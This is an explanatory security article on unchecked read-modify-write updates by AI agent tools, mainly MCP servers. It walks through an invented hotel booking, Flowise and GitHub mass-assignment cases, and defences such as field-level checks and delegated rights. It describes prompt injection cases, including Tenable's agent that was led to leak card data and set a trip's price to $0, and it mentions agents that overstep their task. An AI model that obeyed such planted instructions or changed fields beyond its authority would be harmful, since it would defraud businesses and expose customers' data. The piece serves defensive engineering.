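# Read-modify-write vulnerabilities in AI agent tools: how unchecked updates happen and how to prevent them

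## How AI agents read and change records through tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Many of these actions change records in external systems, such as hotel bookings, customer addresses or support tickets. The agent usually reads a record, changes its own copy and sends that copy back for the system to save. Programmers call this sequence read-modify-write and used it long before AI agents existed.

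An update goes wrong when the receiving server saves whatever arrives, without comparing it with the stored record or checking what the caller is allowed to change. An agent whose only job was to move a date can then alter a price. An attacker may have steered the agent with planted text, the user may have asked for the change, or the model may have made a mistake. Security engineers have no agreed name for this flaw, but the closest is probably mass assignment, in which a server copies every submitted field into the stored record.

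### From a request to a changed record

A tool is a function that a developer describes to the model with a name, a sentence on what it does, and a schema that lists its arguments, their types and which ones are required. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a plain-text data format. The developer's application (or, for a few tools such as web search, Anthropic's own servers) runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The model receives the tool's description, schema and results, but not its code.

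Most agents now reach other companies' systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing and calling tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Automated builds inflate download counts, so growth in tool calls is better evidence of use. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, but it doesn't give the absolute number.

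MCP divides the work among a host, a client and a server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) illustrates these roles with a flight booking. The host is the application that the user talks to, and it runs the model. The client, a component inside the host, exchanges messages with the server. The server offers tools that connect to the airline's systems. The client asks the server for its tools with a `tools/list` message, and the host passes their descriptions to the model. Each time the model emits a call, the client forwards it to the server as a `tools/call` message.

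The record below is invented, as is the hotel system that holds it.

```json
{
  "id": 24,
  "customer": "M. Okafor",
  "start_date": "2026-12-10",
  "guests": 2,
  "price": 1000,
  "status": "confirmed",
  "version": 7
}
```

The last field is a counter that the server raises by one at every save. Suppose the hotel's MCP server offers two tools, `get_booking` and `update_booking`, and Okafor asks the hotel's assistant to move the booking to 12 December. The model writes a call to `get_booking` with the argument 24, and the client sends it. The server queries the database and returns the seven fields to the conversation as text. This text is the agent's base copy, *b*, the version of the record that it read before changing anything.

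Next the model emits a call to `update_booking`, a write tool, which is to say a tool that changes data in another system. Leaving out some metadata that every MCP request carries, the client's message looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_booking",
    "arguments": {
      "id": 24,
      "customer": "M. Okafor",
      "start_date": "2026-12-12",
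      "guests": 2,
      "price": 1000,
      "status": "confirmed",
      "version": 7
    }
  }
}
```

The `id` of 2 near the top identifies the message, not the booking. The arguments are the submitted record, *r*. The stored state, *s*, is the record that the database holds when the message arrives. If the server writes *r* over *s*, raises the counter to 8 and reports success, the assistant correctly tells Okafor that the booking has moved.

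In the ordinary design, the model writes out all seven values again instead of editing the base copy in place as a person would edit a form. Six of those values should be exact copies. Nothing in the message marks `start_date` as the field that Okafor wanted to change, so an accidental change to `guests` would look the same as an intended edit.

The message also contains no record of the earlier read. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions among the revisions in the July 2026 specification, so each request now stands alone. A server that needs to connect one call with another has to issue an identifier and have the model pass it back as an ordinary argument. Unless the hotel's developers build something like this, their server cannot tell from the protocol whether or when the agent read booking 24.

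### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses the web's separate error codes for failures of each. A server returns 401 when a request lacks a valid access token (a string that stands in for a login), and 403 when the token is valid but does not carry enough permission. Permissions take the form of scopes, which are short labels attached to the token. The specification's examples are `files:read` and `files:write`, and a client with only `files:read` gets a 403 when it tries to write.

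Scopes give only coarse control over access. If the hotel issued a scope named `bookings:write`, its holder could call `update_booking`, but the hotel's own code would still have to decide whether that caller may change booking 24 and whether anyone but the hotel's staff may change `price`.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional. Its specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers to validate all inputs and "implement proper access controls", but each developer decides what counts as proper. MCP launched with no authorisation rules. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) recounts that a framework based on the OAuth 2.1 login standard followed in March 2025 and that later revisions tightened it. This framework standardises how callers prove who they are on servers that adopt it, so Dhamsania goes too far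 in saying that MCP never did so. Dhamsania also says that MCP never standardised what callers may touch, which is right for individual records and fields.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency found that many MCP implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to update. The agency gives no counts. Zuplo (2026), a company that sells software for managing APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), surveyed people who build with MCP and reported that a quarter of servers had no authentication. This figure is rough because the respondents came partly from Zuplo's own network. Errico and colleagues cite the security firm Knostic, which found more than 1,800 unauthenticated MCP servers in a scan of the public internet. Both numbers date from 2025, and the situation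 may have improved since then.

When an agent calls a tool, it is not always clear who the principal is, meaning the person, service or agent on whose authority the call is made. Okafor makes the request, but the assistant may connect to the hotel's server with a staff-level token that covers every booking. The assistant could therefore become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own broad rights on behalf of someone with narrower ones.

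An agent's instructions may not come from its user. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in data the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Errico and colleagues give the example of a support ticket containing instructions to collect logs from every data warehouse the agent can reach and upload them to an outside address. They also describe agents that overstep without an attacker, by making well-formed calls while pursuing their task.

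### Replacing a record or changing part of it

The `update_booking` call above is a full-record write: the submitted record replaces the whole of the stored one. The alternative is a partial update, which names only the fields to change. A hotel that offered a `patch_booking` tool of this kind would need far less from the model:

```json
{ "id": 24, "start_date": "2026-12-12" }
```

The server changes the date, raises the version to 8 and leaves the other fields unchanged. The model does not have to repeat the price, so it cannot copy the price incorrectly.

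HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web services use, has a method for each kind of update. PUT overwrites a resource with a complete new body. *PATCH Method for HTTP* (Dusseault and Snell, 2010) added PATCH to the standard, which sends a description of changes for the server to apply. In its API design rules, Google asks for partial updates through PATCH and strongly discourages supporting only full replacement, because adding a field to a record then breaks existing callers. Suppose the hotel adds a `breakfast` field. A program written before the change sends only the original seven fields, so a server that replaces records strictly will erase the customer's breakfast choice every time the program saves. A model can cause the same loss by leaving an optional field out of a full-record write.

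Some APIs use the same call to edit individual fields and to replace a whole record. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.apigateway v1.types.UpdateApiRequest* documents one such call, which accepts an optional field mask, a list of the fields to overwrite. Without a mask, the server overwrites every field. A model that omits the mask therefore turns a one-field edit into a full replacement, and the call still succeeds.

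Partial updates prevent accidents of this sort, but they do not control which fields an agent may change. A server that applies every field it receives will apply `{ "id": 24, "price": 1 }`, which is a valid partial update.

### Why older software got away with it

A write endpoint is the address at which a server accepts changes. Many endpoints have long accepted fields that no user should control, but this often caused no harm because people reached them through a web form. The hotel's old booking page would have had boxes for the date and the number of guests, with the price shown only as text. The endpoint might have saved a new price if it had received one, but an ordinary customer had nowhere to type it.

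A web form can't stop a determined user from changing its values, because the browser sends the form's contents as a plain message that the user can edit before it goes out. MITRE's *CWE-472* describes the error of trusting values that a developer assumes the user cannot change, such as hidden form fields. MITRE is the non-profit organisation that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaws. In the classic case, a shopping cart put an item's price in a hidden field and charged whatever price came back. Columbia University's *Example*, a teaching slide on hidden fields, cites a February 2000 security alert that counted at least 11 shopping-cart programs with this flaw.

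Developers still make the mistake of trusting web parameters that users can change. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-3530* (2025) describes a WordPress shopping-cart plugin that let a visitor without an account swap in the details of a cheaper product and pay its price for a more expensive one. The plugin checked for price tampering, but it computed the check from a different parameter than the one it used to display the product. GCVE's *External Control of Assumed-Immutable Web Parameter*, a database page for the same weakness, lists 229 vulnerabilities. So the weak endpoints were always open to attack. The form only kept honest users, and dishonest ones who made little effort, from changing fields they shouldn't.

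An agent receives the tool's whole schema instead of a form, and if `price` is in the schema, the model can fill in `price`. This would matter less if developers designed their MCP servers for agents from scratch, but in Zuplo's survey, 58% of builders were wrapping existing APIs and only 23% were creating new ones for MCP. The quickest way to wrap an endpoint is to list every argument it accepts.

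Leaving a risky tool out of a user's list does not protect it, because the user can still call it directly if the server does not refuse the call. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from the security-testing software maker PortSwigger, describes an MCP server as a web API, open to requests from any client that can send them.

Suppose Okafor asks the assistant to move the booking to 12 December and set the price to 1. Checking the arguments against the schema will not catch this, since 1 is a valid integer. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask the user to confirm operations, but this will not help when the user wants the discount. The model may well decline. If it does not, only the hotel's server can still reject the change.

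## How an unchecked update lets an agent change any field

Take booking 24 as it stood at version 7, with two guests arriving on 10 December at a price of 1000. Okafor asks the hotel's assistant to add a third guest. The assistant calls `get_booking`, receives the seven fields as its base copy, and writes out these arguments for `update_booking`:

```json
{
  "id": 24,
  "customer": "M. Okafor",
  "start_date": "2026-12-10",
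  "guests": 3,
  "price": 1,
  "status": "confirmed",
  "version": 7
}
```

Two values differ from the base copy. The number of guests has gone from 2 to 3, as Okafor asked, and the price has gone from 1000 to 1.

The call has a valid token and fits the schema, so the server runs its handler, the function that carries out the call. An unchecked handler looks roughly like this:

```python
def update_booking(r):
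    r["version"] += 1
    database.replace("bookings", r["id"], r)
    return "Booking updated"
```

The function never loads the stored booking, so it can't compare the new price with the old one. It also receives no information about the caller, so it would treat Okafor and the hotel's manager alike. It replaces the record, raises the version to 8 and reports success. The assistant correctly tells Okafor that the booking is now for three people. The hotel's log records another successful call to `update_booking`, which looks the same as an honest change unless the log keeps old and new values.

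### Four conditions for a sound write

Call the record that the server holds after the write *s′*. The handler above computes *s′ = r*, so whatever the caller sends becomes the record. A sound server does this only if four conditions hold, and otherwise leaves *s* as it was:

1. The principal *p* may act on this record.
2. The principal may change every field that the write would change: *D(s, r) ⊆ W(p, s)*.
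3. The new values obey the business rules.
4. The caller built *r* on a current copy, meaning that *b* and *s* have the same version.

*D(s, r)* is the server-side diff, the set of fields whose submitted values differ from the stored ones:

*D(s, r) = { f : r[f] ≠ s[f] }*

For the call above, *D(s, r)* is {`guests`, `price`}. It excludes `version` because the server maintains that field and uses the submitted value only for the version check. In a full-record write, any field missing from *r* counts as changed, since saving *r* would erase it.

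The server has to work out which fields changed by comparing the update with its own stored copy. It can't rely on the agent to list them, because a model that altered the price by mistake would probably leave the price off the list, and an attacker would certainly omit it.

*W(p, s)* is the field-level permission, the set of fields that the principal may change given the record's current state. Suppose the hotel lets customers change the date and number of guests on a confirmed booking. Then *W(p, s)* for Okafor is {`start_date`, `guests`}. The set depends on *s* because permissions can change as the record does. For example, the start date should no longer be editable once Okafor has checked in. Since `price` is in the diff but not in *W(p, s)*, a sound server rejects the call and the price stays at 1000.

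The same conditions apply to partial updates, where the diff covers only the fields that the call names.

Each condition can fail while the other three hold:

| What fails | Example |
|---|---|
| The right to act on the record | Okafor's assistant adds a guest to booking 25, which belongs to another customer. |
| The right to change the field | Okafor's assistant lowers the price of booking 24 to 900, a discount that only staff may grant. |
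| The business rules | Okafor's assistant books five guests into a room that sleeps four. |
| The current copy | A receptionist moves the stay to 14 December after the assistant has read the booking. The assistant then adds a guest, and its save moves the stay back to the 10th. |

Programmers call the last of these a lost update, and it can happen with no attacker and no mistake by the model.

The check on the record should be separate from the check on the fields. Making *W(p, s)* empty for every booking that isn't the caller's combines them, but it only stops writes that change something. A write that changes nothing has an empty diff, which is a subset of every set, so it passes. Many servers answer a successful update by returning the whole record, which would let the caller read someone else's booking.

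### Where a bad write comes from

The model may have written 1 in the price field because Okafor asked for it, because someone else planted the instruction in text that the agent read, or because it made a mistake.

A dishonest user can change a field with one sentence in the chat instead of editing a web request by hand, provided that the model follows the instruction.

Injected text can come from someone the user has never met. Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant to process the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to set the price of booking 24 to 1. The receptionist may never see that instruction. CSO, a security news site, reported that the security company Capsule Security found this kind of vulnerability in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without writing code. Text that an outsider submitted through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system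 for storing shared files and lists, could override an agent's instructions and send data to the attacker's server. That attack stole data and did not change a record, but planted text could steer a write tool in the same way.

The model can wrongly change a field without any attacker. It can drop a zero while copying the record, turning 1000 into 100. It may also recalculate the price because a third guest normally costs more, when the hotel wanted its staff to do that. Benchmarks such as τ²-bench, which checks whether customer-service agents follow a company's written policy, test for this second kind of mistake.

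All these causes can produce identical messages. In each case the diff is {`guests`, `price`}, and a server that compares it with Okafor's permissions refuses the write without needing to know the cause. This is an advantage over defences that try to recognise hostile text. A prompt injection filter has to spot the planted instruction among the ordinary ones, and even a perfect filter would let through an error such as the dropped zero.

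The four conditions limit what a bad write can do, but they can't establish that a permitted change is the one the user asked for. In the email example, the principal is a receptionist, and receptionists may change prices, so the diff lies within *W(p, s)*. Only a business rule, such as a minimum price, can still stop the write. Some bad writes meet all four conditions. If Okafor asks for 12 December and the model writes 21 December, the booking is the right one, the field is permitted, the date is available and the copy is current. The server has no evidence that Okafor wanted a different date.

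### Tenable's $0 trip

The security company Tenable demonstrated the price change on a travel agent that its researchers built in Copilot Studio (*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, 11 December 2025). The agent kept its bookings in SharePoint, with invented customer names and credit card numbers, and used three standard SharePoint actions. "Create item" logged a new reservation, "get item" fetched one so that the agent could send a summary, and "update item" let customers change their travel dates or the number of guests.

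According to SecurityBrief, the researchers also instructed the agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking. With these instructions, the agent would not say which tools it had when asked outright. When the researchers reworded the request as a prompt injection, it listed every action with a description.

The first failure was in reading records. Tenable had chosen "get item" over the similar "get items" so that a customer could see only one reservation at a time, but the agent could call "get item" any number of times. When asked for reservations 23 to 25, it called the tool once for each and returned the credit card details from all three in one message. Nothing on the SharePoint side linked a reservation to the customer asking for it. This was a failure of object-level authorisation, the check that a principal may act on a particular record.

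Then the researchers used another injected prompt to have the agent call "update item" on the price, which changed it from $1,000 to $0 and gave them a free trip. They had intended the action for dates and guest numbers, but the agent's edit permission also covered the price field, so they didn't need to break into SharePoint or find a bug in the action.

Tenable calls both steps prompt injection, but the customer typed the prompt, so in the terms used above this was a dishonest user, not a stranger's planted text. The identity rule, as SecurityBrief describes it, would not have protected the price even if the agent had followed it perfectly, because a customer who proved their identity could still have asked for a free trip on their own booking. Protecting the price required a separate limit on which fields could be changed, enforced at the write.

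This was a single demonstration on an agent that Tenable's researchers configured, and Tenable sells software for securing AI systems. It shows that the failure can happen on a widely available platform with ordinary settings, but not how often real Copilot Studio agents are vulnerable or how often a model would refuse.

Tenable advised five measures:

- List the tools that each agent can use and the data stores that they reach.
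- Work out how sensitive the data in those stores is, split the stores where necessary, and set permissions to match the agent's purpose.
- Keep write access to the minimum, and limit it to specific fields or values even if this means restructuring the data.
- Monitor the user prompts that trigger actions.
- Track what the agent does, looking for leaks and departures from its intended function.

Only the advice on permissions and write access would have kept the price at $1,000. An inventory of tools helps a developer notice the problem, and monitoring may reveal the free trip afterwards, but neither blocks the write. Splitting the data helps when a platform's update action can't restrict individual fields. The developer can move prices to a second list that the agent can read but not edit, so the agent can't change a price whatever anyone types.

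### Update endpoints in AI platforms

Software for building agents has had the same flaw in its own update endpoints. Flowise is a drag-and-drop tool for building applications on language models. Its users save each application as a chatflow, and workspaces keep one group's chatflows separate from another's. Vulnerability records from May and June 2026 describe three Flowise endpoints that let a logged-in user set fields that only the server should control. Version 3.1.2 fixed all three.

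One of them updated chatflows. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a caller could set `workspaceId`, `isPublic` and `deployed`, which determine where a chatflow belongs, who can see it and whether it is live. The caller could also change the dates of its creation and last update. *FlowiseAI has Mass Assignment in Chatflow Update Endpoint*, the full advisory as reproduced by the security company Corgea, describes how the reporter captured an ordinary update request, added the extra fields and sent it. The server stored them all, and a database query confirmed that the chatflow had moved to a second workspace. The reporter inferred that the server was merging the request body straight into the database record.

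For a second endpoint the code itself is public. Flowise's evaluators are stored sets of criteria for scoring a model's output. OSV's *GHSA-wxrr-jp8m-qq7f* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, traces the flaw to one line:

```javascript
Object.assign(newEvaluator, body)
```

In JavaScript, `Object.assign` copies every property of one object onto another, so the server copied every field in the request body onto the evaluator. It then replaced some of these values with its own. When a user created an evaluator, the server reset `workspaceId` but kept the submitted `id`, and when a user updated one, it reset `id` but kept the submitted `workspaceId`. Overwriting dangerous fields after the copy protects only the ones that developers remember to include.

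An attacker could update an evaluator in their own workspace and submit another workspace's identifier with the update. The evaluator and its scoring rules would then appear in the other workspace. Identifiers were easy to find because many of Flowise's API responses contained them. The advisory's title calls this a takeover, which is a little misleading because the listed steps move an evaluator the attacker may already edit into someone else's workspace. The main danger is therefore a planted evaluator, not a stolen one. According to the advisory, the original workspace's audit would show nothing odd because the operation looked like a normal update.

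Flowise's developers had already fixed the same pattern in the product's document store by copying only named fields, but they had not applied that fix to evaluators. Version 3.1.2 fixes evaluators with the same kind of allowlist.

The third endpoint updated user accounts. It appears in *CWE-915*, a list kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. A logged-in user could write directly to the stored password hash, the scrambled form in which a server keeps a password. Someone who had briefly hijacked a session could therefore set a new password without the usual verification and keep access to the account.

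9Router, a program that routes requests to AI models, had a simpler version of the flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56679* (2026), its `PATCH /api/settings` endpoint wrote the entire request body to the saved settings with no list of permitted fields. Because PATCH allows partial updates, any logged-in user could send only the `requireLogin` field and turn off login for the whole application, which exposed the routes for API keys and model providers. Version 0.5.4 fixed the flaw.

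Leaving `requireLogin` and `workspaceId` open to change is worse than leaving a price open, because these fields determine who may act next. Once a caller changes the owner of a record, later checks on that record use the new owner, so they may work correctly and still give the wrong person access. The equivalent field in the hotel's booking is `customer`.

In the Flowise and 9Router cases, any authenticated user of an AI platform could make the call. None of these records describes a model making it. They are good evidence that developers of AI software still write unchecked update endpoints, but they don't show how agents behave. A developer who wrapped one of these endpoints as a tool and passed the arguments straight through would let the model change whatever the attacker could. The configuration tool of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, is a closer case because the model itself makes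 the call.

### From GitHub in 2012 to today's names

Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, made this kind of update convenient. One method took all the values in a request and wrote them to the matching fields of a record, a feature that Rails programmers called mass assignment. *GitHub incidents spawns Rails security debate* (Willis, 2012) recounts that the method accepted any field unless developers added an allowlist or a denylist. Programmers had known of the danger since at least 2008, when an article reported that four of the five most popular Rails applications were vulnerable.

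On 1 March 2012, the programmer Egor Homakov opened an issue asking the Rails project to force developers to protect their fields. The maintainers kept the default, and one told him that securing an application was its developer's responsibility. GitHub, which hosted the Rails code, was itself a Rails application with unprotected fields, and Homakov used the flaw to file a bug report there dated 3012.

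GitHub stored the public keys that its users logged in with, and each key's record included a `user_id` field naming the account it belonged to. *How Homakov hacked GitHub* describes how Homakov guessed that this field existed. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2012-2055* explains that a modified request to the form for updating a key could set `user_id`. Homakov assigned his own key to an account with rights over Rails, and he could then add a file to the project.

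According to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2012), the attack happened at 8:49 a.m. Pacific time and the fix came at 9:53. GitHub found that Homakov had compromised three accounts, two of them apparently as tests, and that he could do so because it had not checked incoming form parameters. It suspended him, then reinstated him after finding no malicious intent, as it announced in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012).

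Rails soon changed its code so that developers had to list the permitted fields. People kept arguing about who was to blame, and both sides had a point. GitHub could have protected itself with an existing Rails feature. But if a team of experienced Rails developers had missed it, many less experienced teams would too, and only the framework could protect them all at once. The Model Context Protocol is now roughly where Rails was before the change, because it too leaves each developer to protect the fields.

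MITRE's *CWE-915*, added to its catalogue of weaknesses in 2013, describes a product that accepts several fields for an object but "does not properly control which attributes can be modified". Its official title is "Improperly Controlled Modification of Dynamically-Determined Object Attributes", but most people call the flaw mass assignment, or autobinding in the Spring and ASP.NET frameworks. MITRE recommends allowlists over denylists where there is a choice.

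CIRCL's list had 321 vulnerabilities under CWE-915 in 2026. That count is a poor measure of how common the flaw is, because some entries are PHP object injection, a different attack in the same category, and many unchecked endpoints never receive a public record. A flaw can also be listed under several categories. OSV's *CVE-2026-42863* (2026) lists the Flowise chatflow flaw under CWE-915 and two broader access-control weaknesses.

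In 2023 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, merged two entries from its 2019 API list into one called "broken object property level authorization". The two were mass assignment and excessive data exposure, in which an API returns fields that the caller should not see. OWASP merged them because both result from a failure to check authorisation for individual properties of an object, according to the release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*. In the wording given in Wallarm's *OWASP APIsec Top 10 2023 Reference Guide*, the entry applies to writes when users can change, add or delete a sensitive property that they should not be able to access.

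These names describe a failure of the field check, *D(s, r) ⊆ W(p, s)*. OWASP has a separate category, broken object level authorization, for a server that lets callers act on other people's records. A server can be free of both faults and still save an impossible number of guests or overwrite a newer copy, so no single standard name covers all of an unchecked read-modify-write.

Even for the field check, the agent's case differs from classic mass assignment in one practical respect. *Mining REST APIs for Potential Mass Assignment Vulnerabilities* (Mazidi, Corradini and Ghafari, 2024) describes the usual attack as adding a field that is missing from the API's documentation. The paper's tool, LightMass, looks for candidates by comparing the fields that a read operation returns with those that a similar write operation accepts. A field that appears only in the read is presumably read-only,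 so it is worth testing whether the server saves it when a write includes it.

LightMass flagged 25 of 100 APIs, with 495 suspect fields between them. Mazidi and colleagues thought it unethical to attack live services, so they checked only six open-source APIs that they could run themselves, and confirmed nine vulnerable operations. At least three of the six are deliberately flawed teaching programs, so the result can't show how common the flaw is in real services. One flagged field was a false alarm because the server accepted only a fixed set of fields when creating a record.

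LightMass would not flag the hotel's tools. `update_booking` accepts the same seven fields that `get_booking` returns, so none of them looks read-only. Homakov had to guess that `user_id` existed, whereas the hotel's schema gives the model the name and type of `price`. The classic fix, discarding any field that the interface doesn't list, would not help either, because the interface lists `price` and the server would still save it.

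## Checking who is asking on every write

When a write arrives, the hotel's server has to check whether the principal may act on that booking, even if the same agent read it a minute earlier.

Reading and writing are separate rights. A cleaning supervisor may need to see every booking but edit none of them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) drew this distinction and noted that an owner may revoke someone's access while that person is still using a file. Agents leave more time for this to happen, because an agent can read a booking, work through other steps for an hour and only then write. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends interrupting agents when permissions change during a long task, since a check at the start would miss the change. The write may also name a different record from the one the agent read, such as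 booking 25 instead of booking 24.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the remedy complete mediation. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a teaching page that quotes their list, gives it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For the hotel, the check takes a few lines at the top of the handler:

```python
def update_booking(token, r):
    p = verify(token)
    s = database.load("bookings", r["id"])
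    if s is None or not may_edit(p, s):
        raise PermissionError("No such booking")
    # checks on fields, business rules and version go here
```

The tool takes the principal from the token and never from an argument, because the model writes the arguments. `may_edit` must check the customer in the stored record. If it used the submitted one, Okafor's assistant could pass the check for booking 25 by writing Okafor's name in the `customer` field. The tool returns the same error for a missing booking and a forbidden one, so a caller can't use it to find out which booking numbers exist. The load and the save should also share one database transaction, or the booking could be reassigned to another customer between them.

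Some developers implement login correctly but leave out this check. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes a category for servers that authenticate a client but then run its tool calls without verifying its permissions, and gives the open-source project basic-memory as an example.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the standard account of what goes wrong. Hardy describes it as "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it a licence to write to any file there, so that it could record statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. SYSX also held the company's billing file, BILL, and one user gave that name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence,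 and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to write to BILL. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) generalizes the story into a definition with four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege because of that request. Okafor's assistant meets all four if it holds a staff token and edits booking 25 at Okafor's request.

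Hardy pointed out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when someone gave the compiler the licence. The same can happen to `update_booking`. A handler that only staff could reach, through a back-office screen, becomes dangerous when a developer connects it to a customer-facing agent, even though its code hasn't changed.

Tymshare first added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using. This soon proved inadequate because some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and grant the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for BILL could not make the compiler write to it.

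The hotel's server could likewise issue a long random handle for booking 24 when Okafor signs in. `update_booking` would accept only handles, so the assistant would have no way to refer to booking 25. The server should still tie each handle to Okafor's token, because other people or programs may read the conversation that contains the handle. A handle also doesn't limit which fields can change, so anyone allowed to use it to edit booking 24 could still submit a new price.

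### Whose rights the agent uses

Many agents call every tool through one shared service account that has all the permissions any user might need. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user without access to the personnel database who asks for all employees' salaries. The agent does have access, and if it runs the query, it becomes a confused deputy. Instructing the agent to serve customers only their own records is weak protection, as Tenable's travel agent showed. The shared account also makes the back end's log less useful, since every change is attributed to that account.

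Some designs keep the account's password with an intermediary so that the agent never holds it, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls credential separation. This makes the password harder to steal, but the intermediary can still use it for whatever call the model writes. A shared account is safe only if the server identifies the user and checks their rights before it uses the account.

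With delegated rights, the agent acts under the user's own permissions. Okafor signs in to the hotel and consents, and the hotel's login service issues a token that represents Okafor. The client attaches the token to each call, so the server can refuse a change to booking 25 if Okafor isn't allowed to make it.

Delegation also has to extend to the system that holds the data. In the usual MCP arrangement, the back end receives only the MCP server's identity. If the hotel's server verifies Okafor's token and then calls the booking system under a staff account without any further check, the server becomes a confused deputy. It can avoid this by checking Okafor's permissions itself or by exchanging Okafor's token for one that the booking system accepts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists token exchange among the OAuth extensions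 that support acting on a user's behalf. A back end with its own rules, such as Salesforce's field-level security, can apply the user's limits only if the call carries the user's identity.

A third option is to give the agent an identity of its own, with narrower rights than the user's, and to require both. The fields that the agent may change are then

*W(user, s) ∩ W(agent, s)*

and the same goes for the right to act on the record at all. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a model of this kind, the Triangle of Trust, in which the service verifies the agent independently as well as the user. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise argues that agents should function only with a user's delegation and that access rules should include its constraints and purposes. The user's half of the formula is essential. An agent identity with few rights and no user behind it is just a smaller shared account,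 and it could move the dates of every booking in the hotel.

The table compares the three on four writes, assuming the server checks fields as well as records. The agent identity in the last column may change only dates and guest numbers.

| Attempted write | Shared staff account | User's delegated rights | User's rights and a narrower agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor's assistant edits another customer's booking | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
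| Okafor's assistant lowers the price of booking 24 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| A receptionist's assistant lowers a price because a planted email told it to | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| A receptionist's assistant moves a stay because a planted email told it to | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row shows why it helps to narrow rights by task as well as by role. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for this because they don't specify a task's purpose or when it ends. Surapani and colleagues describe two tools that can be more precise. Rich Authorization Requests are an OAuth extension for attaching structured details of a transaction, and macaroons are tokens to which a holder can add restrictions before passing them on. Either could limit an agent to booking 24 for the next ten minutes.

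This works well when the user names the booking. If the receptionist says "process this morning's email", nobody knows in advance which bookings the task involves. The hotel must then either grant the agent broad rights or have it ask for access to each booking as it comes up.

An agent without permission to make a write can ask a second agent that has it, and the second may treat the request as legitimate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats this as a confused deputy failure and notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends them a prompt. The server could catch the unauthorized request if every request carried proof of the original user, but according to *AI Identity*, published in April 2026, no production-ready standard lets every server along a chain of agents verify that proof.

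### What the measurements of MCP servers found

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, looked for servers that fail to tie authorisation to the caller. They collected 6,137 MCP server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their detector traced the path from an incoming tool call to any sensitive operation, such as a command, a file access or a network request, and searched it for an authorisation check. Where a check existed but might not apply to every call, the detector ran the server and tried the tool. It flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, and sorted the failures into three classes:

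| Class | What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| AuthNone | Runs the tool with no authorisation check | 1,279 |
| AuthCache | Checks once, for example at start-up, and reuses the result for later calls | 242 |
| AuthRuntime | Checks while running, but relies on state in memory or on partial checks that may not cover every call | 1,639 |

The counts in the table are sums of the paper's figures for each type of server. They add up to more than 2,846 because a server can fall into several classes. The breakdown covers only 5,400 servers, about 53% of which were flagged.

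Cached checks are easy to overlook because the code contains a login. In one of the paper's examples, a server for Slack authenticates at start-up with a powerful token and uses it for every later call, so anyone who can reach the server can post messages under the company's account.

About 85% of these projects had no more than 50 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. The popular ones did no better, with the detector judging only 23 of the 66 servers with more than 1,000 stars to be secure. The detector's errors are modest, with a recall for authorisation of about 92% in Python and 90% in JavaScript and TypeScript. A larger caveat is that Huang and colleagues analysed published code, not running services. Many MCP servers run on one person's laptop for that person alone, where a missing check may do little harm. The 46.4% is therefore best read as the share of projects that would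 be unsafe if several callers could reach them.

Huang and colleagues advise developers to bind the token and the caller's identity to a session when a client first connects. The current version of MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that follows it has to identify the caller from each request. Their sample code also compares the stored identity with a name the connecting client supplies, which is safe only if something else has verified that name.

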